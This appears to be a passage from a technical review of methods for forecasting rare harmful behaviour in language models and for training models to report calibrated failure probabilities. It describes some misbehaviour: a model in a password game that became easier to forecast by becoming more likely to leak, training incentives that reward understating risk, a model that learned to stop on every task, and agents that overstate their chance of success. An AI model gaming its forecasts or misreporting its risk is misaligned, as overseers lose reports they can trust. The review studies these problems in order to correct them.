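A developer may want to know about prompts that no test set contains. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, begin with the probability $p$ that each test prompt produces the harmful behaviour. They convert it to a score, $\psi=-\ln(-\ln p)$, and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores:

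$$\ln \Pr(\text{score}>\psi)=a\psi+b.$$

Extending the line gives the score that only, say, 1 prompt in 100,000 will exceed. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, gives reasons to expect such a line for many distributions.

For example, suppose that 1 test prompt in 100 has a failure probability $p$ of at least 1 in a million, and 1 in 1,000 has a $p$ of at least 1 in 10,000. From the first threshold to the second, $-\ln p$ falls from 13.8 to 9.2, a factor of 1.5. If every further tenfold increase in prompts divides it by 1.5, then 1 prompt in 10,000 has a failure probability of at least 0.2 per cent, and 1 in 100,000 has one of at least 1.7 per cent.

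Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 prompts requesting information about dangerous substances to forecast how risky the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 such prompts would be. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time and too low 34 per cent of the time. A simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores was too low 72 per cent of the time. Across their experiments, the extrapolation never covered more than three orders of magnitude, and the test prompts always came from the same distribution as the later ones. Most of the tests also used the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute but leaves out every other way of giving the same information.

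Angell and colleagues replaced that sentence with their estimates for any harmful answer, and found that the forecasts still worked. But the test required little extrapolation, because they used 30 per cent of a set of 7,725 prompts to predict the other 70 per cent. The prompts were rewordings of 309 queries and were split at random, so most queries had versions in both groups.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) supplies the main correction by dividing the forecast error into parts. Sampling noise usually pushes the forecast up, and curvature in the tail can push it either way. A third part arises when later use includes a rare kind of prompt that the test set happened to miss, and it always pushes the forecast down. In one experiment, specially optimised attacks made up 0.32 per cent of prompts. A test set of 44 prompts has an 87 per cent chance of containing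 no attacks, while a deployment of 891 has a 94 per cent chance of containing at least one. No method that uses only the ordinary prompts can forecast the effect of those attacks. On real user prompts marked as toxic, the forecasts for all eleven models tested underestimated the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model until its riskiest cases fall on the line. This cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in the two main experiments, and the worst failures also became less likely. The drop in failures depended on a safeguard. When they rewarded forecast accuracy without it, in a game where the model had to protect a password, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the model had become easier to forecast by becoming more dangerous, with its highest chance of a leak rising from about 0.11 to over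 0.5. The experiments used models of up to 8 billion parameters and mostly artificial tasks, and the training needs risk scores for a deployment-sized set of prompts.

### Measuring expected shortfall

An evaluator who has a sample of losses can calculate their expected shortfall without asking the model anything. *SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) does this for eleven language models on 901 socially sensitive prompts. Three language models judged each answer for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliability. *SHARP* combines their scores into a single logarithmic measure of harm, and its headline figure is the average of that measure over the worst 5 per cent of prompts, about 45.

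The judges were not fully independent, since two of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were also among the eleven models under test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best tail average, 1.69, and Llama 3.1 405B had the worst, 8.40. Abhishek and colleagues argue that averages hide large differences in the tail, but in their main table the mean and the tail average rank the models in the same order except for one neighbouring pair. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a slightly lower mean than Gemini 1.5 Pro (0.45 against 0.46) and a slightly higher tail average (3.78 against 3.50). Some neighbouring models also have scores too close to tell apart with 901 prompts. Abhishek and colleagues say that the scores are not calibrated probabilities of real harm, and that a low score may only mean that a model refused to answer.

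The tail averages in that study measure answers already given to a fixed set of prompts, and no model made any forecasts. Such a measurement can serve as the baseline in a comparative backtest, but it is noisy. The agent in the example week has a true expected shortfall of 208, and an estimate from a record of 901 weeks has a standard error of about 66.

Importance sampling can reduce that error, because the formula for expected shortfall given the quantile $v$ contains only an ordinary average. With losses $y_i$ from $n$ runs of a variant, and weights $w_i$, the estimate is

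$$v+\frac{1}{0.05\,n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\max(y_i-v,0).$$

If the variant loses 1,000 in half its weeks instead of in 1 week out of 100, each such loss gets a weight of 0.02. A hundred simulated weeks then give a standard error of about 20. It would take 9,900 ordinary weeks to get the same standard error.

*Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes another way to save effort. In a workflow with several model calls, an evaluator can often reconstruct the prompt for one step and sample the response without running the earlier steps. The method uses a small pilot to estimate how much the randomness at each step affects the tail average, then divides the remaining samples in proportion, so a step with three times the influence gets three times the samples. A step's frequency and ordinary variance are poor guides to its influence, because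 two steps can be equally common and have the same mean loss and variance when only one of them can produce the worst losses. In an example with ten steps, only one of which can produce the worst losses, the best allocation gives an estimate with a tenth of the variance of one from an equal split.

A pilot can miss the rare outcome that makes a step important, and that step then gets too few samples. Bourigault and colleagues guard against this by basing half the allocation on how often the workflow reaches each step. On a financial question-answering workflow with six model calls, this version had 2.4 to 3.4 times less mean squared error than complete runs at the same cost. They also point out that a simpler calculation is enough when losses of any size happen less often than the tail level, here 5 per cent. The worst 5 per cent then contains all the losses, so expected shortfall is the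 mean loss divided by 0.05.

### How a wrong estimate changes the best report

Suppose an evaluator scores a reported probability $p$ against an estimate $\hat q$ instead of an outcome. Under the Brier score, the expected penalty is

$$\mathbb{E}(p-\hat q)^2=(p-\mathbb{E}\hat q)^2+\operatorname{Var}(\hat q),$$

so the best report is the average value of the estimate. Random error adds noise to the score but leaves honest reporting optimal, provided the estimate is unbiased and the evaluator draws a new one each time. A developer is more likely to compute the reference once and reuse it throughout training. With the uneven variant above, there is then a 90 per cent chance that training rewards the model for reporting about a fifth of its true risk.

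How accurate the reference needs to be depends on its use. A reference that is 28 per cent off gives an honest reporter an Itakura–Saito loss of about 0.03 to 0.05, while a tenfold understatement gives a loss of 6.7. Such a reference is good enough to catch a crude understatement, but not to choose between two estimation methods whose results differ by a few per cent.

The judge's errors do not average out. If the judge catches 90 per cent of harmful answers and wrongly flags 1 harmless answer in 1,000, a model with a true failure probability of 1 in 10,000 gets flagged about 11 times in 10,000. The report that scores best is then 11 in 10,000, and a model that gives the true figure appears to understate its risk elevenfold. Correcting for false alarms requires knowing their rate very precisely. An evaluator who takes it to be 0.0009 instead of 0.001 would estimate about twice the true failure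 probability, and one who takes it to be 0.0011 would get a negative number. Missed failures lower the best-scoring report. If the judge never recognises some kind of harm, that report omits it, and Angell and colleagues warn that a capable misaligned system could produce harm that escapes detection.

The definition of harm can also change after the samples are collected. Liu and colleagues lowered the threshold at which a story counts as toxic and reused the old samples. Their own estimates stayed within about 14 per cent of the reference. At the lowest threshold, the two methods whose sampling had been tuned to the original definition gave estimates about 60 per cent too low, because they had rarely produced the milder stories that now counted as toxic. A model scored against those low estimates would score best by understating its risk under the new definition.

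The choice of queries matters at least as much. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each harmful query 25 times without trying to make it more effective. For one query to Qwen2.5-7B, the estimated chance of a harmful answer rose from 1 in 5,000 to 45 per cent with the most harmful rewording. A report that is accurate for one wording can be wrong by a factor of about 2,000 for another. The mix of users has a similar effect. If hostile users succeed 1 per cent of the time and make up a tenth of the test but only a thousandth of real use, the failure probability is 1 in 1,000 on the test and 1 in 100,000 in real use. A model scored on the test learns to report 1 in 1,000, even if it is asked about real use.

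## Training language models on proper scores

When a developer trains a model on a proper score, the honest report earns the highest average reward, but several common additions to the training change which report earns the most.

### From score to reward

Most of the experiments use a version of a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each question, the model writes $K$ responses, and each response includes a stated probability. Once the outcome is known, the training program gives each response a reward $R_i$, here minus its score so that higher is better, and subtracts the group's average:

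$$A_i=R_i-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}R_j.$$

It then makes responses with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely, in proportion to the size of $A_i$. Subtracting the average doesn't change which report is best, because $A_i$ is a fixed fraction of the difference between a response's reward and the average reward of the other responses, and a response can't affect the others' rewards.

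The agent from the example week causes some loss in 6 per cent of weeks. Suppose it forecasts the same week four times and gets a Brier reward. The table shows $A_i$ for each forecast.

| Stated chance of a loss | Week without a loss | Week with a loss | Average | Average after dividing by the spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.011 | −0.129 | 0.0026 | 0.56 |
| 2% | 0.011 | −0.089 | 0.0046 | 0.55 |
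| 6%, honest | 0.007 | −0.013 | 0.0062 | 0.41 |
| 20% | −0.029 | 0.231 | −0.0134 | −1.52 |

The honest forecast has the best average, although a forecast of zero does better in 94 weeks out of 100.

### Additions that change the best report

Standard GRPO also divides each $A_i$ by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. With this change, the forecast of zero ranks first and the honest one third, as the last column of the table shows. Rewards differ little in a quiet week and a lot in a week with a loss, and a proper score needs that difference to give the rare weeks enough weight. Dividing by the standard deviation gives every week about the same influence. If a group contains only two different forecasts, only the order of their rewards matters. The Brier score then favors the lower forecast on average whenever the risk is below one half, as the absolute error does.

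Turtel et al. and Damani et al. both leave out this division. The division does less harm when a model rates its own answers, because the answers in a group can then have different outcomes. But when failures are rare, most groups still contain none (92 per cent of groups of eight at a failure rate of 1 per cent), and each of those groups pushes the reports towards zero at full strength.

Many developers also penalise a model for drifting from its starting version. The penalty is a coefficient times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ. Under this penalty, the optimal model states each number with a frequency proportional to its original frequency times $e^{u/\beta}$, where $u$ is the number's expected reward and $\beta$ is the coefficient. Suppose the true failure probability is 1 per cent, and the starting model states 0 per cent in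 99 responses out of 100 and 1 per cent in the other. The expected Brier reward is only 0.0001 higher for the honest statement. With Hathidara's coefficient of 0.001, the optimal model makes the honest statement in about 1.1 per cent of responses, up from 1 per cent. The same penalty would hardly slow the correction of a 50-percentage-point error, which lowers the expected reward by 0.25.

Bonuses for middling confidence cause a larger distortion. To keep an agent's reports away from 0 and 100 per cent, Hathidara added $0.4\,c(1-c)$ to the Brier reward, where $c$ is the stated chance of success. If the true chance is $p$, the best report becomes

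$$c=\frac{p+0.2}{1.4}.$$

An agent that is certain to fail then does best by stating a 14 per cent chance of success. An agent that fails once in 1,000 tasks does best by stating a 14 per cent chance of failure, which is about 140 times the true rate.

Hathidara also tried giving successes and failures equal total weight within each group. If one of six equally long attempts succeeds, that success counts five times as much as each failure, and the best single report for the group rises from 17 to 50 per cent.

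### Rewarding correct answers and honest confidence

A model rewarded only for honest confidence could choose to give wrong answers and state zero confidence in them. The method of Damani and colleagues, Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR), therefore adds a reward for correctness:

$$R=z-(c-z)^2,$$

where $z$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has probability $p$ of being correct, the best confidence to state is $p$, as with any Brier score. The expected reward is then $p-p(1-p)=p^2$. Since this rises with $p$, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct.

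The argument extends to other proper scores as long as, at every confidence level, the penalty when the answer is correct exceeds the penalty when it is wrong by no more than the reward for correctness. The Brier score meets this condition with a reward of 1. The log score can't meet it with any finite reward, because its penalty has no limit.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions so that the model would often be unsure. They trained another version on 15,000 mathematics problems. The table compares RLCR with training on correctness alone. The last column gives the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), a common measure of discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly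 chosen correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Test questions | Reward | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Six other sets, after HotpotQA training | Correctness | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Six other sets, after HotpotQA training | RLCR | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |
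| Mathematics | Correctness | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| Mathematics | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 |

RLCR greatly improves calibration with almost no loss of accuracy, but only part of the improvement carries over to new kinds of question. The gain in information about individual answers is also smaller than one might infer from the calibration figures. On HotpotQA, the RLCR model has a Brier score of 0.21, while a model that always stated its average accuracy of 62 per cent would get 0.235. On mathematics, a separate classifier trained to judge the answers had an AUROC of 0.78, higher than RLCR's.

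The reward improved calibration more than the instructions did. Damani and colleagues told the RLCR model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence. When they gave the same instructions to the model trained on correctness, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model still had an error of 0.09 when they told it to skip the analysis.

### Five proper scores on the same questions

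Turtel and colleagues tested whether a developer's choice of proper score matters. They trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model with about 120 billion parameters, to forecast news events such as an election result or a change in tariffs. Each question came with summaries of articles published before a cutoff date, and the outcome became known after that date. They used 7,076 questions for training and 965 for testing. Each training run had 200 steps, with 32 questions per step and eight forecasts per question, which amounts to slightly less than one pass through the training set.

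The five rewards were the log score, the Brier score, the spherical score and two scores from the family that Buja and colleagues described. The spherical score divides the probability given to the actual outcome by $\sqrt{p^2+(1-p)^2}$. One of the last two scores puts most of its weight on fairly low probabilities, and the other puts it near 50 per cent. The table gives the results over five forecasts per test question, with the log score's sign changed so that lower is better. The last row gives the scores of a constant forecast at the test set's base rate.

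| Training reward | Log score | Brier score | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.513 | 0.1653 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Brier | 0.519 | 0.1648 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Spherical | 0.527 | 0.1680 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Weight on low probabilities | 0.522 | 0.1677 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Weight near 50% | 0.554 | 0.1731 | 0.095 | 0.737 |
| Untrained model | 0.559 | 0.1861 | 0.110 | 0.725 |
| Always 28.5% | 0.598 | 0.2038 | 0 | 0.5 |

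Training helped under every score. Training on the Brier score improved the model's Brier score by 0.012 to 0.031 (95 per cent interval) over the untrained model. The score that concentrates its weight near 50 per cent helped least, and the model trained on it wrote the longest responses, averaging about 2,700 tokens, compared with 360 for the model trained on the spherical score.

The differences among the other four are too small to rank them. Turtel and colleagues trained most versions only once, so chance could explain small gaps. When they repeated the log and Brier versions with three random seeds each, the order on the Brier score reversed, with the log-trained models averaging 0.1651 and the Brier-trained ones 0.1662. The log-trained models were still better calibrated, with an average error of 0.043 against 0.066, although the worst of them did no better than a typical Brier-trained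 one. The order also depends on how the evaluator uses the model. With a single forecast per question, the model trained on the score weighted towards low probabilities had the best Brier score, log score and calibration error.

One difference between Brier and log training persisted across seeds. Brier training gave forecasts with more information about the outcome, while log training gave forecasts with less bias and noise, as measured with a statistical model that divides forecast errors into bias, missing information and random noise. This could affect which score a developer chooses if they average many forecasts, since averaging removes noise but can't add information.

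None of this work tests forecasts of rare events. The events happened in 27 per cent of the training questions and 28.5 per cent of the test questions. Turtel and colleagues also clipped every forecast to between 0.001 and 0.999. The log and Brier scores might lead to similar forecasts at these base rates but very different ones for a failure that happens once in 1,000 tasks.

### Agents that predict their own failure

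In October 2026 Hathidara trained agents to forecast at every step whether their attempt would succeed. The experiments used three simulated environments: household chores described in text (ALFWorld), text adventure games (TextWorld) and a shopping website (WebShop).

The first round trained Qwen2.5-7B on recorded attempts. AUROC rose from 0.52 to 0.68 on household chores, from 0.58 to 0.72 on the games and from 0.46 to 0.85 on shopping. Some of this gain reflects only how far an attempt has gone, since long attempts tend to fail. A simple formula using only the step number and output length reached 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80. With those two factors controlled for, the trained agent's confidence still had an AUROC of 0.63, 0.68 and 0.81, while the untrained agent's was near 0.5.

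On the shopping task, Hathidara compared six forms of reward and found AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.88, with overlapping uncertainty. One of the six, absolute error, is not proper and had an AUROC of 0.84. These results don't show that developers can ignore properness, because AUROC depends only on the order of the reports. An agent that divided all its failure probabilities by ten would get the same AUROC.

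The second round trained the agent on its own live attempts at household chores. Calibration error over all steps fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12 across four versions of the reward, while the share of tasks completed stayed at about 20 per cent. As Hathidara points out, much of the improvement came from learning the base rate. On average, the untrained agent gave itself a 48 per cent chance of success, but only about 6 per cent of its steps belonged to successful attempts. This share was lower than the share of tasks completed because failed attempts last longer. The trained versions had Brier scores between 0.044 and 0.054. An agent that always stated the share of steps in successful attempts, which was between 4.6 and 5.7 per cent, would have scored in the same range.

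The bonus for middling confidence can explain most of the remaining calibration error. At those success rates, the reports that score best under this bonus average about 18 per cent. The two versions with the bonus produced reports averaging 16 per cent and had calibration errors of 0.11 and 0.12. The other two versions instead had a bonus for differing from the group's average, and their calibration errors were both 0.05.

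Training improved discrimination somewhat early in the attempts. AUROC for the first three steps rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79, compared with 0.71 for an agent trained only to use the right format. Among the 10 per cent of early steps with the highest confidence, the share that led to success rose from 49 per cent to between 56 and 66 per cent.

Training made the agent better at recognising hard tasks, but not at recognising which attempts at a task would fail. Its confidence at the first step already distinguished tasks it would complete from those it wouldn't. But when Hathidara compared successful and failed attempts at the same task, AUROC over the first three steps was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 afterwards, which is not a reliable change. One cause is that attempts at a hard task often all fail, and training then lowers the stated chance of success for the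 whole task. The evidence on single attempts is also limited, because only 15 to 20 test tasks had both a success and a failure. In the text adventures, the trained agent got better at telling early which attempts would succeed, but a control trained only on format did about as well.

Recognising hard tasks helps a supervisor decide whether to give an agent a task. But a supervisor who wants to stop a run before it deletes a database needs to know which attempt is going wrong, and so far this training has not reliably provided that information.

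### Confidence before and after reasoning

Asking a model for two confidences can separate a hard task from a bad attempt. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) had a model state one confidence before reasoning and another after answering. They scored the first against the share of correct answers in the group of attempts at that task, and the second against whether that one answer was correct. The share is an unbiased estimate of the model's chance of success, so an honest report still scores best in both cases.

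Finlay and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter and a 30-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and compared the second confidence with their own implementations of earlier methods. With the smaller model, the new method had a calibration error of 0.028 and an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.092 and 0.75 for RLCR. With the larger model, the two methods were nearly equal. All these figures are probably a little too good, because they chose the best checkpoint for each method on the same 1,000 problems they used for the reported results.

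When a method asked the larger model for its confidence only before reasoning, calibration looked almost perfect, with an error of 0.023. But the AUROC was 0.51, close to chance, because the model had learned to state nearly the same number every time.

The other result comes from SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions. The models answered only about 5 per cent of them correctly. The smaller model's calibration error was 0.30 with the new method and 0.55 with RLCR. The new method's Brier score was 0.163, more than three times the 0.048 it would have got by reporting 5 per cent for every question. The models had learned to report confidence on problems they usually solved, and much of that confidence carried over to questions they usually got wrong. A model trained on tasks where failures are common could be underconfident on tasks where they are rare.

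Adding several rewards together also caused a problem for the two-number method. All responses to a question share the same target for the first confidence, so if the model states similar numbers in each, the rewards for that confidence barely differ and the correctness reward determines which responses training reinforces. Finlay and colleagues found that the first confidence then narrowed to a handful of values, so they had to train it alone for the first 400 of 500 steps on the smaller model and the first 100 on the larger one.

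### Numbers that the model rarely states

Training can reinforce only the numbers that the model actually states. In samples from three models, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that fewer than 5 per cent of responses stated a confidence below 50 per cent. They also derived how strongly training acts on each number. If the model states the number $i$ with probability $\pi_i$, the push on that number is

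$$\pi_i\,(u_i-\bar u),$$

where $u_i$ is its expected reward and $\bar u$ is the model's average reward. In the earlier example, the model states the true failure probability of 1 per cent in 1 response out of 100, and 0 per cent otherwise. The push towards the honest number is then about one in a million. If the usual report were wrong by 50 percentage points instead of one, the push would be 2,500 times as strong.

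To widen the range of reports, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on examples with equal numbers of each confidence value before applying reinforcement learning. For RLCR, this reduced the average calibration error from 0.14 to 0.09 on mathematics and from 0.31 to 0.18 on other subjects. The fine-tuning helped with all five training methods they tried. They argue that a narrow range of reports stops ordinary RLCR from learning to discriminate, and AUROC did not rise in their training curves. This explanation may be incomplete, because in their final tests on mathematics AUROC averaged 0.82 after ordinary RLCR and 0.72 for the untrained model. The GRPO formula they give also divides by the group's spread, which may have contributed to the poor calibration.

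*ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) avoids sampling the confidence. It reads the model's probability for every whole percentage from 0 to 100, computes the Brier score each percentage would receive, and minimises the average of those scores, weighted by the model's probabilities. On Llama-3.1-8B, this reduced calibration error from 0.48 to 0.04 on HotpotQA, and from 0.28 to 0.11 on average over five sets of questions. The method removes sampling noise, but the training signal for each percentage is still proportional to the probability the model gives it.

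Li and colleagues prove that the best report under this method is the whole percentage closest to the true probability, so any failure probability below half a per cent, such as 1 in 1,000, is best reported as zero. Hathidara also asked for whole percentages, so an agent with a 99.9 per cent chance of success could not report it exactly.

A similar problem affects a model's actions as well as its reports. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave a model a reward for stopping safely that was between those for success and error. They show that once one outcome is nearly certain, the training signal shrinks in proportion to the total probability of the others. In some runs, the model learned to stop every time and never recovered. To prevent this, they reward the logarithms of the probabilities of success and of avoiding errors, which keeps the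 signal strong even when the model almost always stops or almost always makes errors.

### What training on rare harms would need

The first requirement is far more information about failures. Turtel and colleagues' training runs covered 6,400 outcomes each, and Hathidara's live runs had 2,880 attempts. If a harm happened once in 1,000 cases, these runs would have contained about six and three examples, respectively. Scoring against the success rate of a group of attempts helps little at that frequency, because even the 50 attempts per question that Wang and colleagues used would include no failure 95 per cent of the time. In the live shopping experiment, successes were the rare outcome. The agent completed about 1 per cent of the tasks, and only two or three test tasks had both a success and a failure, too few to measure whether training had helped.

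A developer could add more failures to the training data, but this changes the honest report. If half the training cases are failures, a model that can't tell failures from successes learns to report 50 per cent. To restore the true rate of 1 in 1,000, the developer has to weight each failure by 0.002 and each success by 1.998, as in importance sampling. The average training signal is then no stronger than before, but much less noisy. The developer could also score reports against probabilities estimated by the methods of the previous section, which can give a useful target even for a task that has never failed. None of these experiments did that for rare events.

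The score also has to be sensitive near zero, which the Brier score isn't. One candidate is the shifted score for outcomes, described in the section on very small probabilities. It meets the condition of Damani and colleagues without a separate reward for correctness, because it penalizes a failure more than a success whatever the report. But it relies on very large penalties for failures, and many training programs limit the size of each update, as Hathidara did. Such a limit would mainly shrink the updates that contain a failure, which would push reports towards zero, much as dividing by the spread does.

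The model also needs a way to state small probabilities, such as "1 in 10,000", and has to use it often enough at the start for training to adjust how it is used. Finally, the developer needs a test other than calibration error, which can be small even when a report is wrong by a large factor. If a model reports 0.1 per cent for every task when the true risk is 1 per cent, its calibration error is 0.009, lower than that of any trained model in these experiments, although it understates the risk tenfold. A penalty based on the ratio of the reported and true probabilities would reveal the error.

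All these experiments scored yes-or-no outcomes, so none of them trained a model to report how large its losses could be.

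## How well AI systems' stated risks match outcomes

Most language models underestimate their chance of failing a task. The best AI forecasters now seem to be about as accurate as expert humans at predicting world events. Nearly all the evidence for both findings concerns fairly common outcomes, so we can infer little from it about how well AI systems estimate the risk of harms that happen once in 1,000 tasks.

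### Coding agents and their own work

Kaddour and colleagues used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems that usually require changes to several files. GPT-5.2 Codex completed 35 of them, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 27 and Gemini 3 Pro completed 22. For each model, a separate agent built on that model estimated the chance of success from the task and the existing code before the work began, from the finished patch, or from the finished patch with instructions to look for bugs first. The table gives the average stated chance of success, with the AUROC in brackets.

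| Model | Tasks completed | Before the work | Finished patch | Bugs first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 70% (0.62) | 73% (0.58) | 61% (0.55) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% (0.53) | 77% (0.51) | 62% (0.57) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% (0.64) | 61% (0.55) | 47% (0.64) |

A forecaster that stated 50 per cent for every task would have had a Brier score of 0.25. All nine combinations in the table did worse, with scores from 0.26 to 0.77.

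The models also had little ability to tell which tasks would fail. Their AUROCs were slightly higher before the work than after, even though the reviewer of a finished patch had more information. With so few tasks, this difference could be due to chance. The 95 per cent interval for GPT runs from 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and from 0.46 to 0.70 afterwards. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking patch distracts the reviewer from the difficulty of the task. In one case, the agent that saw only the task gave a 45 per cent chance of success because the solution depended on a setting it could not look up. The agent that saw the patch found its logic sound and gave 82 per cent, but the patch failed.

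Asking the models to look for bugs before estimating the chance of success lowered every model's average estimate and more than doubled the cost of a review, from $0.23 to $0.52. GPT's estimates fell by about the same amount on successful and failed tasks (11 and 12 percentage points), so the instruction made it more pessimistic without making it better at telling the two apart. Gemini's estimates fell by 18 points on failed tasks and 5 on successful ones, and Claude's fell by 16 and 8. Those larger drops on failed tasks would be an improvement, but neither model's difference was statistically significant.

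A second opinion from another model is also a weak safeguard. In 87 per cent of cases, all three models agreed before the work began on whether the task would succeed, but only 13 per cent of those shared predictions were correct.

### Estimates that guide decisions

A model might state a high chance of success out of habit but act on a more cautious estimate. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested this by offering models a series of nine contracts for programming tasks. A model could accept or decline each contract, gaining $1 for a success and losing $1 for a failure. The experimenters chose tasks so that the model could solve half of them. A model that accepted every contract would earn nothing on average, while one that accepted only the tasks it could solve would average 50 cents per contract offered.

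Across 512 such series, every model kept stating an average chance of success above 50 per cent, even after seeing its own failures. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and made almost no profit. Claude Sonnet 3.5 lowered its stated chances only somewhat, but by the fifth contract it was accepting about half the offers, and its profits rose. It became more selective but no better at recognising which tasks it could solve.

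The models chose roughly as a cautious decision-maker would after accepting the stated probabilities as true. Their overconfidence therefore looks more like a wrong estimate than a misreport of a correct one. A proper score removes the incentive to misreport an estimate, but a model whose estimate is wrong also has to learn from outcomes, as the models in the training experiments did.

Barkan and colleagues asked models for their chance of success on each of 1,140 short programming tasks before the models attempted them. All the models were overconfident, though most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would fail. Newer and more capable models were not generally better at this. The Claude models were a partial exception, because each more capable version was less overconfident and seemed to distinguish the tasks better.

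In a third experiment, ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic each attempted 499 longer software tasks and gave a new forecast of success after every tool call, such as reading a file or running a test. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. They gained confidence even in attempts that would fail, though more slowly than in attempts that would succeed. Only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident, and models that reason at length before answering did no better than the others.

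Kaddour and colleagues found the opposite trend when a separate agent judged work in progress. Between a quarter and three-quarters of the way through, the average estimated chance of success fell from 67 to 47 per cent for GPT and from 58 to 17 per cent for Claude. But the estimates fell about as much for runs that succeeded as for those that failed, so a supervisor could not have used the decline to decide which runs to stop.

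The difference between the two studies may come from who makes the forecast. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that an agent that has already committed to an action tends to justify it instead of criticising it. That would affect an agent forecasting its own attempt more than a separate reviewer. But the studies also used different models and tasks, so this explanation is a guess.

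Tests from late 2026 still find overconfidence. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) tested eight models, including OpenAI's Sol, on tasks for agents that act in a physical or simulated space. Before starting, the models generally predicted almost complete success. They lowered their forecasts towards the actual result as they worked, and their judgments after finishing were more accurate. Average confidence still generally exceeded accuracy for all eight.

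In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), agents doing long, specialised tasks predicted the score their work would get, rather than a probability, and on average they predicted too high. Giving them more information about the task made their predictions more accurate. They rarely declined to use a specialist model that was worse at the task than they were, possibly because they never tested their own answers against it. Repeated runs of the same agent also often differed in whether they finished at all, so a single run is a poor check on any forecast.

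### What calibration error measures

An evaluator can remove most overconfidence without improving the model. Kaddour and colleagues applied Platt scaling, which fits a curve from stated probabilities to observed success rates, to GPT's reviews of finished patches. This reduced the expected calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01. The curve changes the probabilities but keeps their order, so the AUROC stays at 0.58, which is not reliably better than chance. The error of 0.01 is also lower than one should expect on new tasks. Even a forecaster that always stated GPT's long-run success rate of 35 per cent would typically miss the observed rate by about 4 percentage points on 100 new tasks.

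Calibration error only compares average forecasts with success rates. A system that gave every task the same forecast, equal to its overall success rate, would therefore have a calibration error close to zero over a long record, even though its forecasts wouldn't identify which tasks will fail.

A forecaster that knows something can even look worse than one that knows nothing. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. One forecaster gives each cardinal a 1 per cent chance. Another gives 10 per cent to each of five favourites, including the eventual winner, and about 0.5 per cent to each of the others.

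| Forecaster | Calibration error | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent for everyone | 0 | 0.0099 | 0.056 |
| Five favourites | 0.010 | 0.0085 | 0.032 |

Both proper scores favour the second forecaster, but calibration error favours the first, partly because there is only one conclave. Over many conclaves, the second forecaster could turn out to be well calibrated too. The two would then have equal calibration errors, which still wouldn't show that the second forecaster knew more.

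A useful baseline for an agent's reports is the Brier or log score of a forecast that always gives the agent's own success rate. At the success rates in Kaddour and colleagues' study, that forecast would have had Brier scores of 0.23 for GPT, 0.17 for Gemini and 0.20 for Claude, all better than the models' actual scores.

### The dispute over ForecastBench

AI systems do much better at forecasting world events. ForecastBench is a benchmark of questions whose answers nobody knows when forecasters respond. Half are "dataset questions", which a program generates from data series such as share prices or conflict counts. The other half are "market questions" from forecasting platforms, about events such as elections or ceasefires.

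In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. It was also the first of the systems named on the leaderboard to move ahead of the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

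"Indistinguishable" here means only that the tests did not rule out equal accuracy. The test comparing Cassi's system with the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, and those for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind gave p-values between 0.14 and 0.16. The institute says that the results fit parity better than AI superiority. It also warns that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment that gets less reliable with time.

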